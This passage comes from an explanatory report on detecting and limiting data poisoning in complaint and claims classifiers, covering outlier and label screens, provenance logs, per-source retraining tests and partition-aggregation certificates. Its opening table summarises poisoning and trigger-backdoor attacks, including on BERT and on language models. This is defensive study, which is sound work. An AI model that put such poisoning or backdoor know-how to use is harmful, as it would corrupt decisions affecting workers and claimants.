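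| General damage | Earlier attacks, including one on support vector machines | Often 10–20% of the data | Lower overall accuracy | Often knows the data and the fitted model |
| General damage | TabPFN, 2,000 rows | Poison fraction of 20% | Accuracy still about 99% | Changes labels only |
| General damage | TabICL, 2,000 rows | Poison fraction of 20% | Accuracy down to 87–88% | Changes labels only |
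| One group | Small neural network, income data | 1 fake per genuine group record (about 45) | Down 34 points | Adds wrongly labelled records; has similar data and knows the design |
| One group | BERT with all layers retrained, 12,500 reviews | 2 fakes per genuine group record (about 270) | Down 30 points | The same |
| Trigger | Linear models and neural networks, 1,000–50,000 records | 1 record | Works on every test case | Sets features and label; knows the data's range and the training settings; edits later cases |
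| Trigger | TabPFN and TabICL, 2,000 rows | 10 rows | Works on 96–100% of test cases | Sets features and labels; edits later cases |
| Trigger | Language models, 600 million to 13 billion parameters | 250 documents | Gibberish after the trigger | Writes whole documents; adds the trigger to later prompts |

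## What can screening for outliers and wrong labels catch?

Screening can catch records with extreme values, exact copies of a case, and isolated labels that conflict with those of similar cases. It is much weaker against invented complaints that resemble genuine ones and have accurate labels. False records are usually rare, so most of the records it flags are genuine, and unusual genuine complaints are flagged disproportionately often. An organisation can use screening to choose which records a person should read, but it should not delete records just because they were flagged.

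### Distance from the rest of the class

Koh and colleagues describe a simple screen in their study of data sanitisation, the removal of suspicious records before training. The organisation averages the features of all records with the same label, measures each record's distance from that average, and discards the most distant records. It must first put the features on a common scale, usually by expressing each value in standard deviations from that feature's mean, so that a payment in dollars does not outweigh a delay in days.

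Outlier screening suits poison that relies on extreme values. In a table with 36 independent features, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1, an ordinary record lies about 6 units from the centre (the square root of 36). Nassiri and colleagues planted a trigger value in network data, ten standard deviations from the mean. A record with one such value lies about 11.6 units from the centre, far outside the normal range.

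Other outlier screens measure distance differently. One measures it only along the line between the two class averages, and another flags records that a model trained on the whole archive fits badly. A third flags combinations of values that break the usual correlations between features, which could reveal a strange record whose individual values are all ordinary.

Koh and colleagues set each cut-off to discard a chosen share of each class. At 5%, such a screen removes about 500 of 10,000 records, even from a clean archive. The screens stopped every existing attack they tried, but they found that poison designed to evade common filters could get past the screens.

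Screening by distance from the centre would not have exposed the fakes in the earlier example, in which someone added 21 invented complaints to 40 genuine ones with the same pattern. Investigators had upheld 30 of the 40 and closed ten as unfounded. The fakes have the same features and label as those ten, so they are the same distance from the centre.

### Labels that disagree with similar records

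A screen for flipped labels has to compare each record's label with those of similar records. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) describes a screen that corrects labels instead of removing records. For each record, it finds the k other records with the most similar features. If the share of those records with the most common label reaches a chosen threshold of at least half, the screen gives the record that label. Attackers tend to do the most damage by flipping the labels of clear-cut cases, and these flips stand out because similar cases have the opposite label.

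Paudice and colleagues tested the method on tumour data, handwritten digits and spam, with 100 training records each time. Their attacker knew the training data and the learning method, and chose which labels to flip for maximum harm. Flipping 20% of the labels multiplied the classification error by 2.8 on the tumours, 6.0 on the digits and 4.5 on the spam. After relabelling, the error was close to its original level on the tumours and spam and very slightly higher on the digits. Without an attack, the screen made the classifier slightly worse, probably because it changed some correct labels. Paudice and colleagues do not report how many flipped labels the screen found.

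They also chose k using a trusted set of 100 records that the attacker could not alter. This set was the same size as the training set. A larger k worked better against heavy poisoning, and a smaller k was slightly better when there was little or no poisoning.

The method fails when false records make up most of a record's neighbours. The poisoned pattern contains 30 upheld complaints and 31 unfounded ones, all with identical features. With k set to 60, each upheld complaint has 29 upheld neighbours and 31 unfounded ones. With a required share of one half, the screen would relabel all 30 genuine upheld complaints as unfounded, which is worse than the original attack.

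Confident learning compares each label with a model's predictions instead of with its neighbours' labels. Northcutt and colleagues introduced it in *Confident Learning* (2019) and used it to find existing label problems in well-known collections of images and product reviews. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, describe several variants. One of them works as follows:

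1. Split the archive into parts. Predict the labels in each part with a model trained on the other parts, so that no record influences its own prediction.
2. For each label, average the probability that the models gave it across the records that carry it. This average is the label's cut-off.
3. Count the records whose probability for a different label exceeds that label's cut-off. These are probable errors.
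4. Use the counts to estimate how many records in each class have the wrong label. Flag that many, starting with those whose recorded label received the lowest probability.

Suppose the cut-off for "upheld" is 0.6 and the cut-off for "unfounded" is 0.8. After three fakes, complaints with the pattern score 30/43, or 0.70, for "upheld", so all 13 unfounded ones are flagged as probable errors, including the ten genuine ones. After 21 fakes, the score falls to 0.49, which is below the cut-off, so none of the unfounded ones are flagged. Splitting the archive does not solve this, because most of the fakes remain in the parts used for training. Confident learning therefore suits scattered wrong labels better than a group of false records large enough to change the model's prediction.

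Pickler and colleagues compared it with other methods on seven tables in which they had changed 20% of the labels at random. The method they recommend averages a neural network's predictions throughout training, then measures how far the recorded label's average score is below that of the highest-scoring other label. It relies on the fact that neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual wrong labels. Each method flagged as many records as there were wrong labels, so it raised one false alarm for every wrong label it missed. The table shows detection and false-alarm rates calculated from the published miss rates. For confident learning, it uses the variant described above.

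| Dataset | Confident learning: wrong labels found | Confident learning: correct labels flagged | Averaging method: wrong labels found | Averaging method: correct labels flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 98.6% | 0.4% | 99.8% | 0.1% |
| Satellite | 88.3% | 2.9% | 89.3% | 2.7% |
| Letter recognition | 84.2% | 4.0% | 96.3% | 0.9% |
| Sensorless drive | 80.9% | 4.8% | 99.4% | 0.1% |
| Human activity | 74.4% | 6.4% | 91.7% | 2.1% |
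| Credit fraud | 64.1% | 9.0% | 88.5% | 2.9% |
| Cardiotocography | 59.4% | 10.2% | 69.4% | 7.7% |

Confident learning missed more than a third of the wrong labels in the credit-fraud table, which is probably the closest to insurance claims. *Adaptive Ensemble Selection for Noisy Labels on Tabular Data* (2026) cites earlier evidence that the performance of even strong versions of the method varies a lot between datasets and kinds of error. Results also vary between image datasets. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026), 3% to 8% of confident learning's alarms were false on several image datasets, but 24% were false on another, where about a fifth of the labels were wrong.

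Random errors are also easier to find than many real ones. On four sets of image labels with real errors, the averaging method missed between 13% and 35% of the wrong labels. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) reviewed all 400,000 scanned pages of a standard test collection of office documents and judged about 10.5% of the labels wrong, ranging from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. Yet the best published model's predictions match 98.8% of the labels on the test pages, which it did not train on.

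If the test pages have the same error rate as the rest, a screen that flagged every disagreement with that model could find at most about 11% of the wrong labels. With a model that agrees with 95.9% of the labels, it could find at most about 39%. The models probably agree with so many wrong labels because the errors follow patterns that the models learn. Poison aimed at one kind of complaint also follows a pattern, so results for random errors probably overstate how much of it a screen would find.

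### Copies and near-copies

Alparslan also tested a check for the exact copies used in his attack. Before each prediction, the check searches the labelled rows for one whose features exactly match the new case. It needs no model or cut-off, and it found every false copy.

Even without an attack, the check flagged 2% of ordinary cases on average. It flagged almost none on 19 of the 30 datasets, but 9% on a spam email dataset, 19% on a wine dataset and 29% on a mammography dataset. These are percentages of the cases to be scored, not of the training records, so they are not directly comparable with the false-alarm rates above.

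Alerting staff only when duplicates carry conflicting labels would remove nearly all the ordinary alarms outside the mammography data. But it would miss a single false copy of an otherwise unique case, because that copy has no duplicate to conflict with. Alparslan points out that a false record that merely resembles the target would escape the check altogether.

The check also helps little when records contain few details. If a complaint classifier uses only site, shift and type, every new complaint in the example pattern matches 40 genuine records, so the check would always raise an alarm.

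Screening written complaints requires a search for near-duplicates. Software commonly breaks each text into short overlapping runs of words and measures the share of runs that appear in both texts. If two complaints contain 120 different runs between them and share 90, their overlap is 0.75. An archive of 10,000 complaints has about 50 million possible pairs, so the software first picks likely matches with a quick, rough comparison, then compares those in full. Larson and Leach also searched their scanned pages in two stages, and they judged 1,528 pairs by hand to calibrate the search.

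In one collection that nobody is known to have poisoned, 35.2% of the test pages had a duplicate or near-duplicate among the training pages. Complaint archives also contain innocent near-copies, such as standard forms, forwarded emails, colleagues' joint complaints and grievances written with the same chatbot. Searching for near-duplicates is still useful against large amounts of copied text, because a reviewer can judge the copies as a group, but it would probably not connect 21 separately written accounts of different night shifts.

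### Records that change the model

An organisation can also use influence functions to rank records by their estimated effect on the model. This works best when someone has already questioned a decision. Suppose a night-shift worker appeals after the poisoned classifier scores their complaint at 0.49. If the model has a separate coefficient for that pattern, the 31 complaints with the pattern that are labelled unfounded pull the score down, each with equal influence. A reviewer who reads those 31 will find all 21 fakes.

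A screen of the whole archive is unlikely to produce such a short list. But the ranking cannot separate the fakes from the ten genuine unfounded complaints, and without the appeal nobody would know which score to investigate. The organisation could instead rank records by their effect on the model's total training error, but each fake would then be hard to notice because it is one of 61 records with the same features and has little effect by itself.

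Paudice and colleagues describe a test, proposed by Nelson and colleagues, in which the defender measures how each training record affects the classifier's performance and discards the harmful ones. One way is to train the model with and without the record and compare its errors on a trusted set of cases. The test suits records that do broad harm, such as a spam email stuffed with a whole dictionary. Paudice and colleagues note that it scales poorly. Testing an archive of 590,000 claims this way would take 590,000 extra training runs.

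Testing the fakes in the example one at a time would also miss them. The first fake lowers the pattern's score from 0.75 to 0.73, which changes no decision and so adds no errors. Testing all 21 fakes together would reveal the harm, but only if the trusted set included complaints of the same kind. A random sample of 200 complaints has about a 45% chance of containing none of these. A sample of 2,000 would contain about eight, and removing the fakes would correct a net four errors. The organisation would also need to decide which records to test together, for example by grouping them by source.

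### Most alarms are false

Suppose a screen catches 80% of the 21 fakes and flags 2% of the 10,000 genuine complaints. It flags about 17 fakes and 200 genuine complaints, so only about one in 13 flagged complaints is fake. This is the base-rate problem, in which even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms because nearly all the records are genuine.

The screen is still useful for review. At 15 minutes per record, reading all 217 flagged complaints takes about 54 hours, while reading the whole archive would take about 2,500. Deleting all the flagged complaints would remove 17 fakes and 200 genuine records.

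Catching more fakes would hardly change these proportions. Even if the screen found all 21 fakes, about one alarm in ten would be correct. At the original detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.17% for half the alarms to be correct.

Published tests can make screens look too precise, because researchers usually plant many more errors than a screen would face in practice. On the credit-fraud table, where a fifth of the labels were wrong, 88.5% of the averaging method's alarms were correct. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, the method would flag about 19 fakes and 287 genuine complaints in the employer's archive, so only 6% of its alarms would be correct. Pickler and colleagues also told each method how many records to flag, whereas an employer does not know how many of its records are false.

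False alarms also tend to concentrate where the fakes are. A screen that uses only features and labels cannot distinguish the fakes from the ten genuine unfounded complaints in their pattern. If it flags 80% of the fakes, it will probably also flag about eight of those ten. Automatically deleting every flagged complaint would leave 30 upheld complaints and about six unfounded ones, for a score of 0.83, which is too high compared with the 0.75 before the attack.

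### Fake reports with accurate labels

When an investigator correctly closes an invented complaint as unfounded, the complaint's label is correct. Screening may still flag the complaint if similar ones are usually upheld, but a reviewer who checks only the outcome will clear it.

The reviewer needs to check whether the report was a genuine complaint, and can rarely tell from the features and label. The reviewer may need to know who submitted the report, whether that person works at the site, and whether other reports came from the same account.

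Screening new records before they join the archive makes poisoning easier to catch. A model trained before the attack scores the pattern at 0.75, so 21 new complaints that all end as unfounded would not fit its predictions. The mismatch disappears once the model is retrained on those complaints. But a real change in the workplace can produce the same mismatch. If the employer fixes its payroll system, later complaints about unpaid overtime may be sincere but mistaken, and investigators would correctly close them as unfounded.

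### Genuine complaints that look like outliers

Putting features on a common scale can make a rare value look extreme. If a yes-or-no field is "yes" for 1% of records, its standard deviation is about 0.1, so a "yes" lies almost ten standard deviations above the mean, as far out as the trigger in the network data. If one depot accounts for 45 of an archive's 10,000 complaints, a "yes" in the field that marks that depot lies about 15 standard deviations above the mean. A distance screen strict enough to catch the trigger would probably flag every complaint from that depot.

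Screens that compare a complaint's label with its neighbours' labels can mislabel the first reports of a new problem. Suppose five workers complain about a new chemical, and investigators uphold all five complaints. If the screen compares each complaint with its ten nearest neighbours, only four of those neighbours are about the chemical. If the other six are labelled unfounded, the screen relabels all five genuine complaints as unfounded.

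There seems to be no published count of whose complaints or claims such screens remove, but research on missing data gives reason for concern. *Fairness and Missing Values* (2019) warns that the common practice of deleting rows with missing entries can bias the sample and affect fairness. In the census data it uses, about 6% of people have no entry for either their type of employer or their occupation, and the gaps are unlikely to be random. Deleting outliers could similarly bias a complaint archive, since unusual records are not a random sample either.

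*Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness* (2023) notes that label accuracy often depends on whether someone belongs to a protected group. If investigators wrongly reject most complaints from one group, rejection becomes the normal pattern, and a screen would flag the group's few upheld complaints as likely errors. Automatic correction would then relabel those complaints as rejected.

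Wrong corrections may also do more harm to small groups. *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) measured how label errors affect calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes. On average, the same level of label error changed the minority group's calibration error 1.5 times as much as the majority's. A screen that relabels genuine records creates the same kind of label error, although the experiments did not involve a screen.

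Removing poisoned records does not necessarily make a model fairer. In preliminary tests, *Data Cleaning for Accurate, Fair, and Robust Models* (2019) used clustering to find and remove them. This improved accuracy, but the gain in fairness came from a separate step that gave some records more weight than others.

Another approach adds a fairness limit to label correction. *Fair-OBNC* (2024) ranks the labels most likely to be wrong, then chooses corrections that keep the gap between groups' rates of positive labels below a ceiling. On fraud data with deliberately added errors, it restored the original labels better than the other correction methods tested and left the smallest gap between groups. But similar rates may be the wrong goal for complaints. If supervisors harass one group more often, investigators should uphold more of that group's complaints, and a ceiling on the gap could hide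 the difference.

Before acting on any flags, an organisation can check for this kind of harm by counting the flagged records for each site, language and type of complaint. If a depot accounts for 0.5% of all records but 15% of the flagged ones, the screen may be picking up features typical of that depot rather than signs of poisoning. Someone who knows the site should then read the flagged complaints, which should stay in the archive unless that reviewer finds evidence that they are false.

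## What can provenance checks catch?

Provenance checks can reveal that someone altered a record after filing, who changed its label, and whether records from one source make a classifier worse. They cannot show that a properly filed report is true. If someone submits an invented complaint through the normal form and an investigator correctly closes it as unfounded, nothing in its documented history looks wrong.

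The history can still help, because statistical screens do not use the information in it. In the running example, those screens cannot separate the 21 fake overtime complaints from the ten genuine unfounded ones, but a reviewer can do so with the intake log if the fakes all came through one web form in one week.

### What to record for each case

The table shows what an organisation should record, using one overtime complaint as an example.

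| What to record | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Intake channel | Anonymous web form | Comparing one channel with the rest |
| Times of receipt, closing and later changes | Received 3 March, closed 20 March, changed 2 June | Finding bursts and late changes |
| Verification status | Time records checked, no such shift found | Separating invented incidents from unproven ones |
| Who set or changed the label, and why | Handler 12 chose "unfounded"; handler 31 changed it to "upheld" on appeal, after finding the missing time records | Tracing label flipping |
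| First dataset version that included the record | April | Knowing which models learned from it |

Suppose a complaint is labelled "unfounded" when a model is trained in April, and the label is corrected to "upheld" in June. The correction has no effect on the model until the next retraining. An organisation that kept only the current label could not explain why the April model gave similar complaints low scores.

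The verification status needs its own field because "unfounded" can mean that the shift described in the complaint never took place or that the only witness had left the company. The same field can mark injury claims that an insurer paid automatically, so nobody mistakes an automatic closure for an examiner's decision.

A tabular foundation model that reads a live table has no dataset version to record. Alparslan recommends logging the labelled rows used for each prediction, along with their source and the state of the software that assembled them. The log would preserve a false row even if someone deleted it right after the prediction, and an insider who knew this might be less likely to add one.

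### How hashes, signatures and logs reveal tampering

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short code, called a hash. Changing a single character of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. An organisation can compute a record's hash when it closes the case and again before training. If the two hashes differ, the record has changed in between.

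A database administrator who changes a label could replace the stored hash too. An append-only log makes this harder. Staff correct mistakes by adding entries, never by overwriting them, and the software computes each entry's code from the entry and the previous code:

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Changing entry 500 therefore changes every code from the 500th onwards. The administrator could recompute them all, but the new codes would not match a copy an outside auditor already had. The organisation should send the auditor the latest code regularly, for example every day.

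A digital signature links an entry to a person. A case handler signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An administrator without the private key cannot forge a label change in the handler's name. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) proposes protecting training data with this kind of cryptography instead of using machine learning to detect the poison.

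All these tools protect whatever is already in the archive, including its errors. A handler who wrongly closes a sound complaint as unfounded can sign the false label with a valid key. Hashing 590,000 old claims today would reveal later changes to them, but not changes made last year.

A permanent log can also conflict with a duty to delete personal data. One solution is to keep only hashes in the log and store the complaints themselves in an ordinary database, so that staff can delete a complaint without breaking the chain of hashes. But someone could still identify predictable data from its hash, for example by hashing every email address in the staff directory and looking for a match. To prevent this, the software can add a long random value to each record before hashing it, and delete that value along with the record.

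### Training with and without each source

Provenance records can also help to find poison that nobody tampered with after filing. In 2017, Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues described a method in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* that tests all the records from one source together:

1. Group the untrusted records by source, such as the device or account that sent them.
2. Train one model on all the untrusted records and another without one source.
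3. Compare the two models' accuracy on a trusted set of records that someone has verified.
4. If the model without the source does better, remove that source permanently. Then test the next one.

Testing all the records from each source together makes their harm easier to see, since one fake overtime complaint changes no decisions but 21 together do change decisions. It also takes far fewer training runs, because it retrains the model once per source rather than once per record.

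Baracaldo and colleagues tested the method on support vector machines, using simulated devices that each sent either only genuine records or only poisoned ones. In the first experiment, the data had two features and two classes, and the attack flipped labels and moved the features towards the other class. With ten devices sending genuine records and two sending poisoned ones, the attack lowered accuracy by about 20%. The method began to help only when the trusted set contained at least 120 records. With 280, it did almost as well as removing all the poisoned records.

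The table gives average accuracy when each device sent 50 records. The comparison method tests the effect of individual records.

| Compromised devices | No defence | Test by source | Test by record | All poison removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.8% | 83.4% | 89.0% | 93.1% |
| 20% | 62.1% | 72.8% | 65.9% | 93.0% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 83.3% | 50.0% | 92.5% |
| 70% | 50.0% | 56.3% | 50.0% | 91.4% |

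Testing by source was worse than doing nothing when one device in ten was compromised, probably because the method sometimes removed an honest device, discarding 50 good records at once. When half the devices were compromised, the method worked well with 50 records per device but did not help with 100.

The second experiment used 120 records, 20 of them poisoned, to train a classifier to distinguish handwritten 4s from 0s. A trusted set of 90 records improved accuracy a lot, and one of 150 made it nearly as high as it was without poisoning. These trusted sets were about as large as the training set, so an organisation with that many verified cases could train on them instead.

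Baracaldo and colleagues also proposed a version for organisations with no trusted records. It trains on half of each source's records and evaluates on the other half. When it tests a source, it leaves that source's records out of the evaluation, because their false labels would make the source's poison look accurate. In a small simulation, removing the poison from the training data alone appeared to lower accuracy from 82% to 78%. Accuracy rose to 93% when the researchers also removed it from the evaluation data.

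In a 2018 follow-up, *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments*, Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues added a calibration step to reduce false alarms. It measures how much accuracy changes when the model gains or loses a batch of genuine records, and flags a source only if its effect exceeds the average change by more than one standard deviation. With 300 trusted records, the method improved accuracy even when 70% of the data were poisoned. Without trusted records, it was no better than doing nothing once the poisoned share reached 25%.

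That limit could still flag many honest sources. If their effects follow a bell curve, about 16% of them, or eight out of 50, will exceed it by chance. A limit of two standard deviations would flag about one in 50 honest sources but miss more poison.

One poisoned source can also hide another. In one simulation, device A shifted the model's boundary between the classes, and device B sent false records that counted as correctly classified only under the shifted boundary. Removing A lowered the measured accuracy from 89% to 78%, so A looked legitimate. B could also use false records to make a legitimate device look harmful. Baracaldo and colleagues suggest retesting every source whenever the method flags one, which in the worst case multiplies the number of training runs by the number of sources.

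Both studies used small datasets and simulated devices. They mainly tested attacks on overall accuracy, so they give little direct evidence about attacks that target one kind of complaint.

### A burst of reports from one channel

Suppose the 21 fake overtime complaints all came through a web form in the same week. The employer treats that week's submissions as one source and trains the classifier twice, once with them and once without. The pattern scores 0.49 with them and 0.75 without.

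To find out which model is right, the employer needs trusted cases of the same kind, and a random sample may contain none. The employer could instead have a second investigator re-examine 20 older overtime complaints. If the investigator confirms 15 of them, the model trained with the week's submissions gets five right because it escalates none of the 20, while the model trained without those submissions escalates all 20 and gets 15 right.

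The version without trusted records could also find this burst, but the signal would be weak. If half the pattern's genuine complaints and 11 of the fakes are in the training half, removing the fakes corrects ten decisions among about 5,000 evaluation cases. Ordinary variation between sources could hide a change of only 0.2 percentage points. Listing the changes separately for each type of complaint would make the problem easier to see.

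An attacker can also split the fakes across channels. If 33 fakes are spread evenly over three channels, removing any one channel leaves 22 fakes and a score of 0.48. No decision changes, so all three channels pass. To catch this, the employer would have to test combinations of channels or group the complaints by something else the fakes have in common.

The method can also remove genuine complaints that correct past mistakes. Suppose investigators had upheld only 10 of 40 complaints about a chemical because they overlooked evidence. A new hotline then brings in 20 well-documented complaints, and investigators uphold them all. The score rises from 0.25 to 0.5, and the classifier starts to escalate such complaints. The model trained with the hotline's records matches only 10 of the 40 older labels, while the model trained without them matches 30. An automatic test would therefore discard the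 hotline's records. Someone should read the complaints first and check whether the older labels were correct.

Investigators can also work backwards from one disputed decision. *Poison Forensics* (2021) describes tools that start with a misclassified case, identify the training records responsible, and use provenance logs to find where those records came from. If a worker appealed against the 0.49 score, the logs would show that 21 of the 31 unfounded complaints behind it arrived through one form in one week.

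### Matching checks to attackers

| Attacker | Useful checks | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider who floods a form | Model comparison by channel and week | Fakes spread over channels and months |
| Supervisor or employer | Model comparison by workplace | Unrecorded pressure on an investigator |
| Case handler | Log of label changes; second review of a sample | False first decisions outside the sample |
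| Database administrator | Hash chain with a copy held outside | Changes made before the log began |
| Vendor that pools clients' data | Signed list of sources; model comparison by client | False records that nobody has noticed |

Separation of duties is the most important measure against poisoning by insiders. The handler who decides a case should not be able to approve later changes to its label or choose which records enter training. The administrator who runs the database should not control the log. Alparslan recommends read-only access for everyone who does not need to record cases, and equally strict limits on who can change the software that assembles a model's data.

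A log of label changes cannot reveal that a handler originally chose the wrong label. A second investigator could re-examine a random sample of each handler's cases without seeing the original outcome. If five of a handler's 100 closed cases have false labels, a sample of 20 has a 68% chance of including at least one. Two honest investigators may judge the same evidence differently, so a disagreement does not prove bad faith.

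An employer that uses a vendor's pooled model cannot inspect the other clients' records, so it has to rely on its contract with the vendor. The contract could require the vendor to keep a signed list of sources for every dataset version, test the model with each client's records left out in turn, and retrain it if a client's data turn out to be false. Many employers are uneasy about sharing their claims, but the vendor could run these tests without showing one client's claims to another. The Department of Labor's compliance plan for federal AI rules describes contract language it is drafting for AI products and services, which would be a natural place to require signed source lists.

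### Anonymous reports

Requiring a staff login would keep most outsiders off a complaint form, but genuine complainants would know that their employer could identify them. A night-shift worker with a serious complaint about the manager who sets the rota might then stay silent. The classifier would learn mainly from complaints by people who were willing to be identified.

A login may also protect less than it appears to. Employees can file invented complaints under their own names. If a form asks only for a name and address, outsiders can use a real person's details, as many did when submitting fake comments to the Federal Communications Commission.

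Whistleblower law often protects confidentiality and forbids retaliation without giving everyone a right to report anonymously. The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 lets each member state decide whether organisations must accept anonymous reports. Staff who handle a report must generally keep the reporter's identity confidential, and an anonymous reporter who is later identified has the same protection from retaliation as a named one. The directive protects reporters who had reasonable grounds to believe their report was true, even if they were mistaken, but member states must penalise knowingly false reports. A closed case labelled "unfounded" is therefore not evidence of bad faith. The directive covers breaches of EU law in listed fields such as product safety, so many ordinary workplace grievances fall outside it unless national law goes further.

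In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires listed companies to give employees a confidential, anonymous way to raise concerns about accounting and auditing. A company that required a named login for this channel would risk breaking the law. The Occupational Safety and Health Act forbids retaliation for safety complaints, and workers who request a federal inspection can ask the agency to withhold their names from the employer.

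Several checks work without a name:

- Investigators can compare the report with facts the employer already holds, such as whether the shift took place.
- The form can give the reporter a case number and a passphrase, so that investigators can ask questions. A reporter who does not reply may be frightened, so silence should not count as proof of a fake.
- The employer can hand out sealed one-time codes without recording who received which. Cryptographic "blind signatures" do the same electronically, because the server signs each code without seeing it and cannot later link it to a worker.
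- The organisation can investigate a report immediately but wait a few months before using it for training, which leaves time to notice a burst.

One-time codes block outsiders and limit how many reports each worker can file, but they do not stop an employee from lying. In a team of four, the details of a complaint may identify the reporter anyway. Network addresses can also identify people, so an employer that promises anonymity should not keep them just to make reports easier to group.

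Excluding all anonymous reports from training would create another weakness. Suppose 16 of the 40 genuine overtime complaints were anonymous and investigators upheld all 16. Without them, 14 of the remaining 24 are upheld, and the score falls from 0.75 to 0.58. Five fake complaints submitted with a name would then bring the score below 0.5, compared with the 21 fakes needed when anonymous reports are included.

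### Guidance from NIST and the security agencies

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against" in AI 100-2, its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It suggests access controls, data cleaning and validation, and proof of a dataset's origin and integrity, but only to reduce some of the risk. It also describes "clean-label" attacks, in which the attacker controls the training examples but not their labels. In its example, attackers upload malware to a shared database, where antivirus software labels it. An outside complainant is in a similar position, able to write a complaint but not to choose its label.

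On 22 May 2025 the US National Security Agency announced joint guidance on AI data security (NSA, 2025). Its co-authors include two other US agencies and the cyber security centres of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The version from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) recommends a signed, append-only database in which whoever revises the data signs the revision. It advises organisations to verify the database's certificate before each training run and, if the check fails, to stop training and audit the database. The agencies also advise buyers to ask data and model providers to certify that their products are free from known compromised data, but such a certificate does not cover poison that the provider has not discovered.

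Some of the advice needs adapting for complaints. The agencies say that a gradual change in a model's performance is more likely to be ordinary drift, and an abrupt one is more likely to be an attack. But a chemical leak can produce 50 genuine complaints in a day, and an attacker can file two fake ones a month for a year. The agencies also advise against storing suspicious data. But an employer may have to investigate a suspicious complaint and keep it as evidence, so the employer should exclude it from training without deleting it.

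Advice for collections such as Wikipedia applies more easily here. Someone who knows when a collector will copy the site can insert false edits just beforehand, so the agencies recommend copying at random times or freezing edits long enough to review them. An employer with a fixed retraining date could likewise stop adding new records several weeks before it.

### The EU AI Act

Article 10 of the EU AI Act sets data-governance rules for high-risk systems that rely on trained models. Providers must address where their data came from, how staff labelled and cleaned them, and what biases they may contain. The data must be representative enough for the system's purpose and as free of errors as possible. Provenance records would help a provider show this, although Article 10 does not require hashes or append-only logs.

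Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act requires providers, where appropriate, to take measures against attacks on training data. The European Commission's *Article 15* page names data poisoning in its non-binding summary. The paragraph begins with a duty to resist "unauthorised third parties", which leaves some doubt about whether it covers attacks by a handler who is allowed to edit records or a complainant who uses a public form. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) finds legal problems and shortcomings in Article 15 more generally.

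Alparslan points out that the Act defines training data as data used to fit a model's parameters, but the labelled rows that a user supplies to a tabular foundation model are not used to fit any. He leaves the legal status of those rows to lawyers.

Annex III of the Act, which lists high-risk uses, does not mention complaint scoring by name. Its employment category includes systems that make decisions affecting the terms of a working relationship, or that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour. A score that influences discipline could fall under it, while software that only sorts complaints by topic probably would not. A model that a public agency uses to help grant or refuse injury benefits may fall under the category for essential public benefits. Private claim triage is less certain, because the insurance category covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance.

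A provider can claim an exemption if its system does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and poses no significant risk. A provider would struggle to argue this for a score that determines whether anyone investigates a complaint. The exemption never applies to an Annex III system that profiles people, for instance by using workers' health and past claims to predict how long they will stay off work.

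The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026, but for systems under Annex III the date is now 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*. Until then, an EU employer that wants a vendor to document its training data has to rely mainly on data-protection law and its contract with the vendor.

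## How can training and monitoring limit the damage of records that get through?

An organisation can train many models on separate sets of records and use the majority decision, which guarantees that up to a known number of false records cannot change a decision. The guarantee is weakest for rare kinds of complaint, and splitting the records can cause wrong decisions on those complaints even without an attack. Other ways of making training more robust have similar drawbacks. The organisation therefore also needs to test each new model before release, review a random sample of automatic decisions, and be able to undo a poisoned model's decisions.

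### Voting among separate models

The voting method is partition aggregation, which Levine and Feizi (2020) introduced in *Deep Partition Aggregation*. It has three steps:

1. Compute a number from each record's own contents and use it to assign the record to one of k parts.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Let every model classify the new case, and choose the class with the most votes.

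A false record enters only one part, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose an employer uses 50 parts, and the models vote 38 to 12 to escalate a complaint. Each fake can move one vote to the other side, so 12 fakes could bring the result to 26–24, which still favours escalation. A thirteenth could produce a tie. If ties count as losses, a vote of a to b withstands

(a − b − 1)/2

injected records, rounded down. To withstand the 21 fakes in the earlier example, the complaint would need 47 of the 50 votes. Even a unanimous vote withstands only 24.

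Levine and Feizi call this number a certificate. It holds regardless of what the fake records contain, and it covers removed records as well as added ones. If the 38–12 vote comes from an archive that already contains 12 fakes, deleting them would not change the decision. An employer can therefore use the certificate without knowing whether the archive is clean. But a certified decision can still be wrong, because the genuine records may lead the classifier to the wrong answer.

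Certificates also cover backdoors, according to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), as long as the trigger has no effect on a model trained on clean data. An altered record counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, so the 38–12 vote withstands only six altered records. A flipped label counts as only one change if the employer assigns records to parts by their features alone.

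The guarantee fails if one record can affect several parts. For example, if the employer assigned records to parts in order of arrival, one extra record would move all the later ones to different parts. Features drawn from other records cause the same problem. The South Australian model uses a worker's earlier claims, so a false claim could change the features of that worker's later claims in other parts. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the method to linked records, provided that each item still affects only one part. An insurer could try to meet this condition by keeping all of a worker's claims in the same part.

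An employer could also assign all the reports that arrive through one form in one week to the same part of the training data. The certificate would then count weekly batches instead of records, and 21 fakes from one batch could change only one vote. But the parts would differ in size and in the kinds of complaint they contain.

### What splitting the records costs

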